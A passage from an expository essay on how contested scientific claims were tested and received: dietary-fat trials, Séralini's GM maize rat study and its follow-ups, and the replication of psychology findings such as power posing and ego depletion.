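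Ramsden and colleagues suggest several innocent reasons for the delay. The investigators may have wanted to know whether the theory was wrong or the trial was flawed, suitable statistical software was scarce, and journals might have rejected a result so contrary to prevailing belief. But Frantz told the journalist Gary Taubes that the delay was because the team had been disappointed with how the trial came out.

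The investigators had also planned to compare the arteries and hearts of patients who died, but never published the autopsy results. Ramsden's team found 149 of the 295 autopsy files, which recorded at least one past heart attack in 41% of the oil group and 22% of the control group. With half the files missing, the team called this finding provisional.

### Objections to the reanalyses

The most startling finding in the 2016 paper was that each 30 mg/dL fall in cholesterol was associated with a 22% higher risk of death. This is weak evidence against the diet, because serious illness can lower cholesterol. The association was also just as strong in the control group, whose diet had hardly changed, so corn oil cannot have caused it there. There was no such association among people under 65. Adjusting for changes in weight and blood pressure did not remove the association, but Ramsden and colleagues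 acknowledged that this part of their analysis could not establish cause.

Walter Willett, who chaired Harvard's nutrition department, called the paper a "historical footnote" in a reply on the *BMJ*'s website. His specific objections were stronger. Hospitals were discharging psychiatric patients in large numbers at the time, and about three quarters of the participants left within a year. The diet contained more linoleic acid than any health body recommends and almost no omega-3 fats, another kind of polyunsaturated fat that may protect the heart. Willett also pointed out that the main result had been in print since 1989.

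The Minnesota trial had a short follow-up, and its published rates imply only roughly 125 heart attacks and sudden deaths in each group. With so few events, the data are compatible with anything from about 17% fewer on corn oil to about 35% more. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large, rapid benefit, but it provides little evidence about a benefit that takes years to appear.

Willett was less convincing when he called the switch to polyunsaturated fat probably the most important reason for the 60% fall in American heart deaths since the 1960s. Smoking and medical treatment also changed over those decades. An argument from national trends has much the same weakness that Yerushalmy and Hilleboe found in Keys's graph.

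The American Heart Association also discounted both trials. Its advisory, *Dietary Fats and Cardiovascular Disease* (Sacks, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 2017), objected that the margarines contained trans fats, which form when manufacturers harden vegetable oil and which raise the risk of heart disease. Sacks and colleagues considered this a fatal flaw in the Sydney trial. Ramsden's team had argued that the Sydney margarine probably contained little trans fat, because the investigators chose it for its ability to lower cholesterol, and that men in the control group were eating ordinary margarines that contained more. Neither side can prove its case, because no one recorded how much trans fat the men ate.

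Some supporters of the trials have also overstated their findings. *Analysis of 26 Studies of the Impact of Coconut Oil* (2025) describes both trials as finding significantly more deaths in the linoleic acid group, but the Minnesota trial found no significant difference in deaths between its two groups.

### Taubes and Teicholz

Taubes attacked the hypothesis in *Science* in 2001 and reached a much larger audience the next year with an article in the *New York Times Magazine*. Nina Teicholz, also a journalist, published a bestselling book, *The Big Fat Surprise*, in 2014. Both argued that officials had adopted the hypothesis on poor evidence and that carbohydrates were more to blame than fat for chronic disease.

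The critics' best objection is to how experts choose evidence. Sacks and colleagues based their case on four "core" trials, which together showed 29% fewer coronary events when vegetable oil replaced saturated fat. Taubes objected that they had found a reason to reject every trial that contradicted their conclusion. His suspicion is reasonable, because Sacks and colleagues wrote their selection rules after the results were known.

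The four trials also had faults. The largest reduction, 41%, came from a study of two Finnish mental hospitals that swapped diets after six years. Another group of reviewers rejected that study because it compared only two hospitals. Of the other three trials, only the Oslo trial found a statistically significant reduction in its main outcome.

But the result does not depend entirely on which trials are selected. Sacks and colleagues cite two analyses that included the Minnesota trial and found 19% fewer cardiovascular events. They also cite one that included the Sydney trial but not the Finnish study and found 27% fewer. Taubes also counted the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of almost 50,000 American women, as evidence against the hypothesis. Women on the trial's diet cut all kinds of fat and replaced them mostly with carbohydrates. The diet lowered LDL cholesterol by only about 3%,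 so the trial hardly tested the claim about vegetable oil.

In a 2015 *BMJ* article, Teicholz argued that the expert committee behind that year's guidelines had not systematically reviewed the evidence on several topics, including saturated fat. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American consumer group, organised a letter in which more than 170 scientists listed what they considered factual errors and called for a retraction. The list was rigorous criticism, but a retraction would also have withdrawn objections that the signatories had not refuted. In December 2016 the journal refused to retract the article, though it corrected some points. Two outside reviewers had found that Teicholz's criticism of the committee's methods was within the bounds of scientific debate.

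Congress had meanwhile asked the National Academies to examine how officials produce the guidelines. Their 2017 report recommended more rigorous and transparent methods. Popular criticism probably contributed to that review, though it changed procedures more than it changed estimates of the risk from fat.

Publicity also brought in money for an experiment. In 2012 Taubes co-founded a non-profit organisation to fund tests of his ideas about carbohydrates and obesity. One trial it supported, at Stanford, assigned 609 overweight adults to a healthy low-fat or low-carbohydrate diet for a year. The low-carbohydrate group lost 6.0 kg and the low-fat group 5.3 kg, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the result went against his ideas.

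The argument over Keys himself has been less productive. In 2017, 13 years after he died, a group including Willett published a defence of him. Oldways, an organisation that promotes Mediterranean diets, summarised it approvingly. Harcombe opened a reply, *The Seven Countries Study*, by saying it was arrogant to call the document a "white paper".

### Where the evidence stands

The best-supported version of the hypothesis is narrower than the one the public heard. In 2020, Lee Hooper and colleagues reviewed 15 randomised trials for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. They found that cutting saturated fat for at least two years reduced cardiovascular events by about 17%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 30%, but had little or no effect on deaths. A December 2025 review in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* found worthwhile benefits over five years for people at high risk of heart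 disease, but little or none for people at low risk.

Ramsden's team and the Heart Association seem to contradict each other partly because they studied different outcomes and oils. Ramsden's team mainly counted deaths and looked for the effect of oils rich in linoleic acid. Sacks and colleagues, writing for the Heart Association, counted coronary events and included trials that used soybean oil, which also contains some omega-3 fat. A diet could prevent some non-fatal heart attacks without measurably changing how many people die during a trial.

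The replacement food also matters. Sacks and colleagues report that in large American studies of people's ordinary diets, replacing 5% of calories from saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat was associated with a 25% lower risk of coronary disease. Replacing it with refined starch and sugar was not associated with a difference in risk. *Saturated Fatty Acids and Cardiovascular Disease* reports a smaller reduction, 9% fewer coronary events, in pooled studies of linoleic acid. People who choose vegetable oil may have other healthy habits, so the trials are better evidence of cause.

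The 2025–2030 US dietary guidelines came out on 7 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Updated 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2026), the administration set aside its expert committee's scientific report. Morrison Foerster's *New U.S. Dietary Guidelines Released* notes that officials had suggested they would revisit the advice on saturated fat. But they kept the limit at 10% of calories, the same figure as in the Senate's 1977 goals.

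The Nutrition Source's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030* describes a new food pyramid that features steak, full-fat milk and butter, which gives a different impression from the limit on saturated fat. For someone who eats 2,000 calories a day, that limit is about 22 grams, the amount in 35 grams of pure dairy fat. CSPI complained that the pyramid misrepresents the guidelines' recommendations. Anyone can check this objection by comparing the two.

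### Whether official adoption weakened the testing

Once institutions have endorsed a claim, a trial that contradicts it may look like a failed trial, and few people will fund a test of advice that everyone is already receiving. Something like this probably happened with dietary fat, but the Minnesota trial ended four years before the Senate's goals, so government policy cannot explain the first years of delay in publishing the results. The Heart Association's advice might, although the team presented its results at the association's own meeting. Researchers in many fields also leave disappointing results unpublished when no policy is at stake.

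In 1971 a government panel advised against a definitive trial of dietary fat and heart disease, which it estimated might cost as much as $1 billion. Sacks and colleagues estimate that such a trial would need 20,000 to 30,000 participants who kept to their diets for at least five years. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for cheaper studies instead. One of them, reported in 1984, found that the drug cholestyramine reduced heart attacks and heart deaths by 19% in men with high cholesterol. That supported the link between cholesterol and heart disease. A conference at the National Institutes of Health then recommended a low-fat diet for nearly the whole population, though the trial had not tested diet.

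Publicity also made the advice harder to test, because as more people believed it, it became harder to find a comparison group that wasn't following it. In the Sydney trial, some men in the control group switched from butter to polyunsaturated margarine on their own after their heart attacks, and the group's cholesterol fell by 5.5%.

However, public money paid for the Minnesota trial, and the hypothesis's most famous proponent helped design a test that could have refuted it. Official interest therefore led to some of the best evidence against the hypothesis, and may then have discouraged the researchers from publishing it. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register trials before enrolling patients, which makes an unwelcome result harder to leave unreported, whatever the official advice.

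## Genetically modified maize and tumours in rats

The investigators in the Minnesota diet trial took 16 years to publish their main result. In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen in France, reported that rats developed more tumours and died sooner if they ate a genetically modified (GM) maize or drank water containing traces of the weedkiller used on it. His team announced the result with a book, a film and a press campaign. The European Union later paid for a much larger trial of the same maize.

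### The experiment

The maize, NK603, carries a gene that lets it survive Roundup, a weedkiller whose active ingredient is glyphosate. Monsanto, an American company, sold both and had tested the maize on rats for 90 days. Séralini's team fed it to rats for two years, almost a full lifespan.

The study first appeared in *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. *Republished study* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014) describes 200 rats in ten groups of ten males and ten females. The control group ate ordinary maize and drank plain water. Three groups ate diets containing 11%, 22% or 33% NK603, a genetically modified maize, and three ate diets with the same percentages of NK603 sprayed with Roundup in the field. The last three ate ordinary maize and drank water containing Roundup, with the lowest concentration below the European limit for drinking water.

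The team reported two to three times as many deaths among treated females as among control females, along with earlier and more frequent mammary tumours. Treated males had more liver and kidney damage and up to four times as many large tumours, though the control males had only one. The team proposed that Roundup caused these effects by disrupting hormones, and that the inserted gene did so by changing the plant's chemistry.

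The numbers of females with mammary tumours, out of ten in each group, were as follows. In the control group it was five.

| Treatment | Lowest dose | Middle dose | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NK603 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| NK603 sprayed with Roundup | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Roundup in water | 9 | 10 | 9 |

### Why ten rats are too few

The team used Sprague-Dawley rats, a strain that often develops tumours without any treatment. Five of the ten control rats had tumours, but with so small a group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Across the nine treated groups, 72 of 90 females (80%) had mammary tumours, which is still within the range for the controls.

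Suppose that 70% of untreated females in this strain develop mammary tumours within two years. A group of ten would have five or fewer affected rats about 15% of the time, and nine or ten about 15% of the time. With nine treated groups, the chance that at least one group would have nine or ten affected rats is about 77%, even if the treatments did nothing.

Every treated group had more affected females than the control group, but all nine comparisons used the same ten control rats, so the comparisons were not independent. If two more of those rats had developed tumours, the control group would have equalled or exceeded four of the nine treated groups. If we pool all the treated females, chance alone would produce a control group with so few affected rats about one time in twenty. That is a reason to run a larger experiment, but very weak evidence that the maize causes tumours. Researchers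 would need about 40 rats in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in tumour incidence from 50% to 80%.

Tumours also did not increase steadily with the dose. Séralini and colleagues suggested that the effect reached its maximum at low doses, as some effects on hormones do. This is possible, but without a dose response it is harder to tell a real effect from chance.

They also defended their group size. International guidelines for long-term toxicity studies call for 20 rats of each sex per group but require blood tests on only half of them, and Monsanto had tested the blood of ten. This reasonably defends the number of rats used for blood tests, but not the number used to count tumours. Séralini and colleagues themselves wrote that larger studies were needed to confirm or refute the trends in tumours and deaths.

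### The release

Journals often send papers to journalists early under an embargo, which bars them from publishing anything about the paper before a set date. Journalists normally use the time to ask other scientists for comment. According to *Nature*, which was not among the chosen outlets, Séralini's team gave the paper only to selected journalists who signed a confidentiality agreement that barred them from discussing it with other scientists before the embargo ended. If an early disclosure put the study's release in question, the damages would be "a refund of the cost of the study of several million euros".

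These journalists therefore could not include an independent assessment in stories published as soon as the embargo ended. The magazine *Le Nouvel Observateur* ran the headline "GMOs are poisons", a claim about all genetically modified organisms, although the study had tested only one maize, on groups of ten rats. Some politicians called for tighter rules or bans.

Séralini told *Nature* that he had not designed the experiment to detect differences in tumours, because earlier research gave him no reason to expect any. Yet his campaign presented the tumours as the main finding. The ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, took the unusual step of condemning the campaign as inappropriate for an objective scientific debate. It reminded researchers working on controversial subjects to report their results to the public responsibly.

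### Criticism, retraction and republication

The embargo did not delay criticism for long. Scientists raised objections within days, and in early October the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment published initial reviews. Both concluded that the data did not support the paper's claims, mainly because the groups were too small. International guidelines recommend at least 50 rats of each sex per group in cancer studies, and at least 65 if fewer than half are likely to survive for two years. The supplier's figures showed that only a third of males and under half of females in this strain survived that long. This criticism was rigorous because anyone could check the guidelines and the survival figures.

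Séralini refused to give the two agencies his data until EFSA released all the data behind its 2003 approval of NK603. His complaint about secrecy was fair, but withholding his own data also prevented others from checking his claims. He told *Nature* that "lobbies passing themselves off as the scientific community" were attacking him. *Special report* (2023), by CRIIGEN, the French campaigning research group that worked with him on the study, reproduces his team's claim that 75% of the first week's critics were plant biologists, some of whom were developing patents on GM crops, but plant biologists can still assess the number of rats in a study.

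The journal retracted the paper in November 2013, 14 months after publishing it, which was fairly quick compared with the retractions for mistakes that Zheng and colleagues studied. According to CRIIGEN, the editor found no fraud or incorrect data, but judged the results inconclusive because of the group size and the strain of rat. Séralini and three colleagues objected in *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment* that the journal had known the group size and strain when it accepted the paper. They also pointed out that the journal had since appointed a former Monsanto employee, who had already written to complain about their study, as an associate editor.

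These are reasons to question how the journal reached its decision, but they do not strengthen the evidence about tumours. Retracting a paper for a weakness visible from the start also makes it easier for the paper's supporters to allege censorship. *Environmental Sciences Europe* republished the paper in June 2014, and its editor noted that republication implied no judgement of the content.

### Three publicly funded programmes

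Three research programmes then reported on whether GM maize harmed rats. The French deputy Gérard Menuel put their total cost at more than €15 million in a written question (Assemblée nationale, *Conclusions d'études commandées relatives à la toxicité ou non des OGM*).

| Programme | Funder | Maize | Longest trial | Rats of each sex per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | European Union | MON810 | 1 year | 10 to 20 |
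| GMO90+ | French government | MON810 and NK603 | 6 months | 30 |
| G-TwYST | European Union | NK603 | 2 years | 50, plus 20 killed at one year |

GRACE is the least relevant to Séralini's claims because MON810 is a different maize, which produces its own insecticide and does not tolerate Roundup. The project's researchers tested diets with 11% and 33% MON810. *Ninety-day oral toxicity studies on two genetically modified maize MON810 varieties* (Zeljenková, Ambrušová and colleagues, 2014) reports the shorter trials, and *One-year oral toxicity study on a genetically modified maize MON810 variety* (Zeljenková, Aláčová and colleagues, 2016) reports the longer one. In its reply to Menuel, the French agriculture ministry said that GRACE had found no effect on health.

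*The GMO90+ Project*, published in December 2018, looked for early biological signs of harm, including changes in gene activity and in the chemicals the body produces. The researchers used eight diets, some with NK603 treated with glyphosate. They found no such signs that they could attribute to the genetic modification. The ministry said the differences they did see had more to do with the maize variety and where it grew. INRAE's *MON 810 and NK603 GM Maize* (2018), a statement from France's agricultural research institute, adds that examinations found no damage to the liver, kidneys or reproductive organs. But the study lasted six months, which is too short to test a claim about tumours that mostly appear in the second year.

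Only G-TwYST (GM Plant Two Year Safety Testing) tested the same maize for as long as Séralini had. Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*, used 720 rats in the two-year trial alone. They chose Wistar rats, which live longer than Sprague-Dawley rats and develop fewer tumours. The test diets contained 11% or 33% NK603, either unsprayed or sprayed once with Roundup, and the control diet contained 33% ordinary maize.

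The team also invited criticism before starting. It wrote to more than 700 regulators, companies, campaign groups and researchers at each stage, and 70 of them, from 19 countries, took part. They sent 158 written comments, and the team published a reply to each. At their suggestion, the team measured hormones and added a 90-day trial of diets with up to 50% maize. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research website, the 90-day trial replaced a planned two-year study of MON810.

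Participants who wanted to see the detailed draft results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, as Séralini's journalists had. But this agreement was meant to let them criticise the results before publication, and 35 signed it. The team later put the raw data in a public database.

### What the two-year trial found

Steinberg and colleagues concluded that neither form of the maize had harmed the rats. Mammary tumours were about as common with GM maize as without it. The pathologist counted each type of tumour separately and recorded 22 cases among the 50 control females, 25 among those fed a diet with 33% unsprayed NK603 and 19 among those fed a diet with 33% sprayed NK603.

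The numbers of rats that died early were less uniform.

| Early deaths | Control | 11% NK603 | 33% NK603 | 11% sprayed | 33% sprayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Males, out of 50 | 18 | 14 | 17 | 18 | 27 |
| Females, out of 50 | 24 | 26 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Both, out of 100 | 42 | 40 | 37 | 37 | 44 |

Significantly more males died on the most sprayed maize than in the control group (27 versus 18, p = 0.03). Females on the same diet had seven fewer deaths than the controls, a difference that was close to significant (p = 0.07). The team made eight such comparisons. If the maize had no effect, the chance that at least one would show an increase with a p-value of 0.03 or lower would be about 22%.

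The team's explanation was that these males had grown heavier, and that heavier rats get fatal pituitary tumours sooner. Seventeen of these males died of such tumours, compared with 12 control males, though about 60% of each group had the tumours by the end. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because nobody knows why the males were heavier. The CORDIS summary attributes the deaths to the males eating more, but also describes their food consumption as similar to the controls'.

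### How far the supporters' reply holds

In 2020 Séralini published a response calling for the retraction of the G-TwYST paper. GMWatch, a website that campaigns against GM food, summarises it and adds further objections in *Call for retraction of EU-funded G-TwYST study on GM maize* (2020). Both emphasise the increase in deaths among male rats, and they are right that it was statistically significant and that the paper's abstract does not mention it. But neither addresses the lower death rate among females on the same diet. In Séralini's study the females had shown the clearest rise in deaths, so the G-TwYST trial contradicts that part of his result.

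Séralini also pointed to changes in sex hormones. In one of the 90-day trials, all four groups of females on GM maize had lower oestradiol levels than the controls. This finding has the same weakness as his tumour counts, because one unusual control group could produce all four differences. Across all the trials, about 5% of 3,472 comparisons were significant, as one would expect by chance.

GMWatch's stronger objection is that the pathologist who examined the tissues knew which diet each group of rats ate, although the staff who looked after the rats did not. Steinberg and colleagues say that this is standard practice and helps pathologists notice subtle damage. However, it is hard to reconcile with the project's own quality criteria, under which staff who analyse animal samples should not know the diets. Knowing the diet could have influenced the tumour counts, though not the number of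 deaths.

The choice of rats matters less than Séralini's supporters suggest. GMWatch argues that Wistar rats are too resistant to tumours, but up to 44% of the control females developed mammary tumours, so the rate had plenty of room to rise or fall. Still, a trial with 50 or more Sprague-Dawley rats per group would have answered Séralini more directly, and CRIIGEN is right that €15 million could have paid for one.

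Séralini's best point is that none of the three programmes repeated the part of his experiment with the highest tumour counts, in which females drank Roundup in their water. G-TwYST also revealed little about the effects of residues, because its sprayed maize contained hardly any glyphosate, while all the diets, including the control diet, contained small amounts from other ingredients. Séralini argues that this contamination made the control rats ill and hid the effect of the maize. That claim is specific and could be tested with cleaner feed. But GMWatch goes too far in saying that Séralini's control rats had five to eight times fewer tumours and diseases than G-TwYST's. Half of his control females had mammary tumours, which is no lower than the rate in G-TwYST.

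CRIIGEN also claims that G-TwYST's regular blood and urine tests did not go beyond one year. But Steinberg and colleagues reported both at 24 months, though they tested the rats less often than Séralini had.

G-TwYST could easily have missed a small effect. It reports that, with 50 rats per group, a disease affecting 10% of controls would have to become about three times as common for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial is still good evidence against the large effects that Séralini reported.

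### What the publicity achieved

Publicity probably led to the two-year trial. The European Union's call for proposals listed Séralini's study among the concerns for researchers to address. Steinberg and colleagues wrote that nothing in the original safety assessment would have justified more animal tests. Without public attention, specialists would most likely have dismissed the paper and gone on to other work. The link to publicity is weaker for GMO90+, which was part of a French research programme that began in 2010.

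The money went to the maize that had been in the news, which was not necessarily the most useful kind to test. Testbiotech, a group critical of genetic engineering, points out in *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603 does not provide evidence* (2018) that NK603 is an old variety. Newer kinds combine several added genes, and none has had a long-term feeding trial.

Testbiotech nevertheless accepted that the G-TwYST diets had caused no clear harm, and welcomed Séralini's paper having led to the test. It also reported that Séralini's own group had examined gene activity in the rats in 2017 and failed to confirm the damage. Testbiotech is the best example of a sceptic of GM food accepting the result, though it still wanted far fewer approvals of GM crops.

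The people most committed to either side changed their views less. Séralini and CRIIGEN continued to defend the 2012 findings and to accuse their critics of serving industry. Séralini also accused Steinberg of failing to declare ties to an organisation funded by food and chemical companies. Supporters of GM crops overstated their case too. According to GMWatch, one French association announced that all three programmes had disproved Séralini's results, though only G-TwYST had tested the same maize for two years.

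The new evidence did not change EU policy either. Steinberg and colleagues concluded that routine feeding trials added nothing useful to the other safety checks on GM crops. Bio Based Press reports that the European Commission kept its requirement for 90-day trials, citing remaining uncertainties and the support of most member states.

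## The claim that much published research does not replicate

Checking Séralini's claims about maize took a two-year trial with 720 rats, whereas psychologists can often replicate an experiment with a few hundred students. From 2005 some researchers warned that much of the published literature, which doctors and governments act on, would not replicate. The press made the warning famous, partly by reporting on two popular psychological findings that failed to replicate. Both findings show what can happen to an easily tested claim after it becomes famous, though neither is itself a warning of danger.

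### Power posing

In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported an experiment with 42 people. Those who held expansive postures for two minutes felt more powerful and took more risks with money than those who held cramped ones. The expansive group's testosterone also rose, and their cortisol, a stress hormone, fell. Cuddy presented the idea in a 2012 TED talk that tens of millions of people watched. According to Fortune (2016), she promised that such postures could "significantly change the way your life unfolds".

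Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people and an experimenter who did not know which posture each person held. People in expansive postures felt more powerful, by 0.34 standard deviations. But the postures had no significant effect on hormones or risk-taking, and the small differences in testosterone and risk-taking were in the opposite direction from those in the original experiment.

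The original team replied with a review of 33 studies. According to Big Think, they also pointed out that the replication, unlike earlier studies, had not deceived its participants. Joseph Simmons and Uri Simonsohn then examined the p-values in those 33 studies and found no sign of a real effect. A real effect produces many very small p-values, while selective reporting of chance results does not.

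In September 2016 Carney posted a statement, reprinted in Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author*, saying that she no longer believed the effects were real. She disclosed that the team had tested about 25 people, then 10, 7 and 5 more, checking the result each time. Stopping as soon as any of four checks looks significant roughly doubles the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The team had also asked many questions about feelings of power and reported the ones that "worked". Yet the effect on feelings was the one that Ranehill and colleagues reproduced.

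Cuddy continued to defend the research, and her 2018 analysis of 55 studies found good evidence for some effects, especially on feelings. TED's page of corrections to the talk, *Amy Cuddy's "Your body language may shape who you are"*, now reports Carney's reversal and the mixed results. Few people who popularise a finding tell their audience so plainly that it is in doubt.

The 2010 experiment was already famous when Ranehill and colleagues tried to replicate it, but its fame probably did not prompt them to do so. They say they originally designed their study as an extension of the experiment, which suggests that they expected to build on its result. The link to publicity is much clearer for Simmons and Simonsohn, who first published their analysis in a 2015 blog post about the evidence behind "the most popular TED talk".

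### Ego depletion

Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the theory of ego depletion in 1998. It holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so someone who has just resisted a biscuit should give up sooner on a difficult puzzle. Baumeister's book *Willpower*, written with the journalist John Tierney, became a bestseller in 2011. Friese, Loschelder and colleagues note in *Is Ego Depletion Real?* (2019) that even President Obama said he had changed his behaviour because of the idea.

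A 2010 meta-analysis of published experiments estimated the effect at d = 0.62. But such averages can be too high when failed experiments go unpublished. A 2015 meta-analysis that tried to correct for this produced estimates from −0.27 to 0.24, depending on the method. Defenders of the effect objected that ten graduate students with little experience had run more than a quarter of the studies it included.

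Three large projects then tested the effect directly. In each, people did either a tiring task or an easier one, then a second task that needed self-control.

| | 2016 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups taking part | 23 laboratories | 36 laboratories | 14 samples |
| People | 2,141 | 3,531 | 2,078 |
| Tiring task | Judging words on a computer by where the letter "e" falls | Crossing out "e"s under complex rules, or writing a story without certain letters | 30–40 minutes of a demanding attention task |
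| Effect (d) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

The first project was *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), led by Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis. "Preregistered" means the researchers recorded their methods and analysis before they began. Both men had worked on the 2010 meta-analysis that found a large effect, so they were not hostile to the theory. *Discover* reports that 22 of the 23 laboratories had predicted at least a small effect.

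Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Misguided Effort With Elusive Implications*, objected that participants in the replication had no habit to resist. In the usual version of the task, people first get into the habit of crossing out every "e" and then have to resist it, but the replication skipped the first step. Baumeister had suggested other procedures, which the organisers rejected because they wanted a computerised task that would work in any language. He and Vohs had nevertheless approved the final choice, and they accepted that the burden of proof now lay with them.

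The better test they had promised was *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). Experts on ego depletion proposed the tasks, and 20 of the laboratories used one that instilled the habit first. Because the team also included Hagger, Chatzisarantis and the prominent critic Michael Inzlicht, the project was close to an adversarial collaboration. The planned analysis found no significant effect. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of about the size the team had specified. The planned analysis excluded 30% of the participants, mostly for reasons such as making too many errors. Including everyone gave an effect that was barely larger but statistically significant (d = 0.08).

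*Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect by making the first task several times longer. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister says this should settle the case. He argues that if the hundreds of earlier successes were luck, just as many studies would have found the opposite. That doesn't follow, because researchers who expect one result can discard or rework studies that go the other way. He also attacks his critics' motives by suggesting that most of them cannot get their own theories to work.

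In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht accepts the new result but says it shows ordinary mental fatigue. The original theory held that a few minutes of self-control were enough to cause ego depletion, and most of the roughly 1,000 published studies used short tasks. Baumeister now also calls ego depletion "a kind of fatigue", so the two sides have moved closer together.

Ego depletion was also famous before anyone tested it on this scale. But Hagger's team credited the critical meta-analyses, not the book or the press coverage, with prompting their project. Specialists had enough reason to test the idea because hundreds of their own papers relied on it.

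### Ioannidis's calculation

The general warning owes much of its fame to *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a 2005 paper by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis. He calculated the chance that a statistically significant finding is true, which depends on three quantities:

- R, the ratio of true hypotheses to false ones among those that researchers test
- α, the chance that a test of a false hypothesis gives a significant result, usually 5%
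- 1 − β, the power of a study, which is its chance of detecting an effect that is real

The chance that a significant finding is true is then (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α).

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so that R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses, is about 0.11. If their studies have 50% power, they detect 50 of the true effects. They also get significant results for 5% of the 900 false hypotheses, which is 45. Of the 95 significant findings, 50 are true, or 53%. With 20% power, which is common in fields that use small samples, the figure falls to 31%.

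Ioannidis then added bias, meaning the fraction of results that would otherwise have been negative but that researchers report as positive, for example because they tried several analyses. If that fraction is 20%, the studies with 50% power produce 60 true findings and 216 false ones, so 22% of the findings are true.

Specialists soon criticised the argument. In 2007 the statisticians Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland objected that Ioannidis treated all significant results alike, though a p-value of 0.0001 is much better evidence than one of 0.049. They also argued that his most pessimistic conclusions came mainly from the amount of bias he assumed. The example supports them, since even 20% bias turns a small majority of true findings into a large majority of false ones. In 2014 Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek used p-values from the abstracts of leading medical journals to estimate that about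 14% of the reported findings were false, but Ioannidis disputed their data and method.

*The Atlantic* profiled Ioannidis in 2010, and *The Economist* put the problem on its cover in 2013. Goodman and Greenland had replied to him well before either, so their criticism did not depend on the magazine coverage. Nobody could settle the argument by calculation, because it depended on how many tested hypotheses were true and how much bias affected the research.

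### One hundred psychology studies

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers organised by the psychologist Brian Nosek, repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008, and reported the results in *Science* in August 2015. Of the original studies, 97% had found statistically significant effects, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

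The project was front-page news. Six months later *Science* published a letter by Daniel Gilbert, Gary King, Stephen Pettigrew and Timothy Wilson, who argued that the data were consistent with psychology being highly replicable. They wrote that some replications differed too much from the originals. In one original study, Stanford students watched a video of other Stanford students discussing race and admissions, but the replicators showed it to students in Amsterdam. Gilbert's team also noted that 60% of replications succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the plan, compared with 15% when they had not.

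Their other main argument used data from an earlier project in which about 35 laboratories had each repeated the same set of studies. The pooled data confirmed 85% of the effects. Gilbert's team calculated that the success rate would have been 34% if each study had had only one replication, as in the 2015 project.

Christopher Anderson and colleagues from the 2015 project replied in the same issue that Gilbert's team had misunderstood how often a replication should fall within the original study's margin of error. They also argued that endorsement did not show that a faithful replication would succeed, since authors who doubted their own result might have been less willing to endorse a plan. They thought neither an optimistic nor a pessimistic conclusion was justified yet. But 82 of 99 effects were smaller the second time, which selective publication of large effects explains more easily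 than chance differences between laboratories.

Two other researchers, Alexander Etz and Joachim Vandekerckhove, used the project's public data to test both positions. In 2016 they reanalysed 72 of the studies and found that in 64% of them, neither the original nor the replication gave strong evidence either way. This supported the view of Gilbert's team that single replications are weak evidence, but it also meant that those original studies were weak evidence.

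A 2020 project, Many Labs 5, tested the argument about endorsement. Its researchers took ten of the replications whose plans the original authors had criticised, had experts review improved plans, and ran both versions in several laboratories. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 under the old plans and 0.05 under the improved ones. Improving the plans therefore raised the correlation very little, at least for these ten studies. The letter had led to a direct test of its argument, but the results came four years later and got far less press coverage than the dispute.

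### The quarrel over tone

In September 2016 a draft column by Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, leaked online. Fiske complained that critics were attacking researchers on social media without review, and that people were leaving the field because of "methodological terrorism". The published version omitted the phrase. The statistician Andrew Gelman answered with a long history of the technical problems, including errors in one of Fiske's papers.

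Some of the hostility was real. Critics directed much of it at Cuddy, who had given the famous talk, and much less at her two coauthors. Defenders could be rude too. In 2014 Gilbert called replicators "shameless little bullies" on Twitter.

This quarrel does not seem to have displaced the technical one, since most of the largest tests came after 2016, including Many Labs 5 and the second ego-depletion project. The same people often took part in both quarrels. Gilbert insulted replicators and later wrote the most detailed criticism of their work, and Baumeister's essay mixes an attack on motives with points about experimental design. The insults may still have driven some people away, as Fiske said, but nobody has counted how many.

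### Later replication projects

The largest recent project is SCORE, which the American defence research agency DARPA funded. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 49% of 164 papers replicated successfully. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. In about a tenth of the papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

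The researchers chose papers at random from 54 journals instead of picking famous ones, though practical limits affected which replications went ahead. Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, notes that psychology had received most of the attention since 2015. In SCORE, 49% of psychology papers replicated, the same as the overall rate, so the field's bad reputation is probably due largely to its having been tested first.

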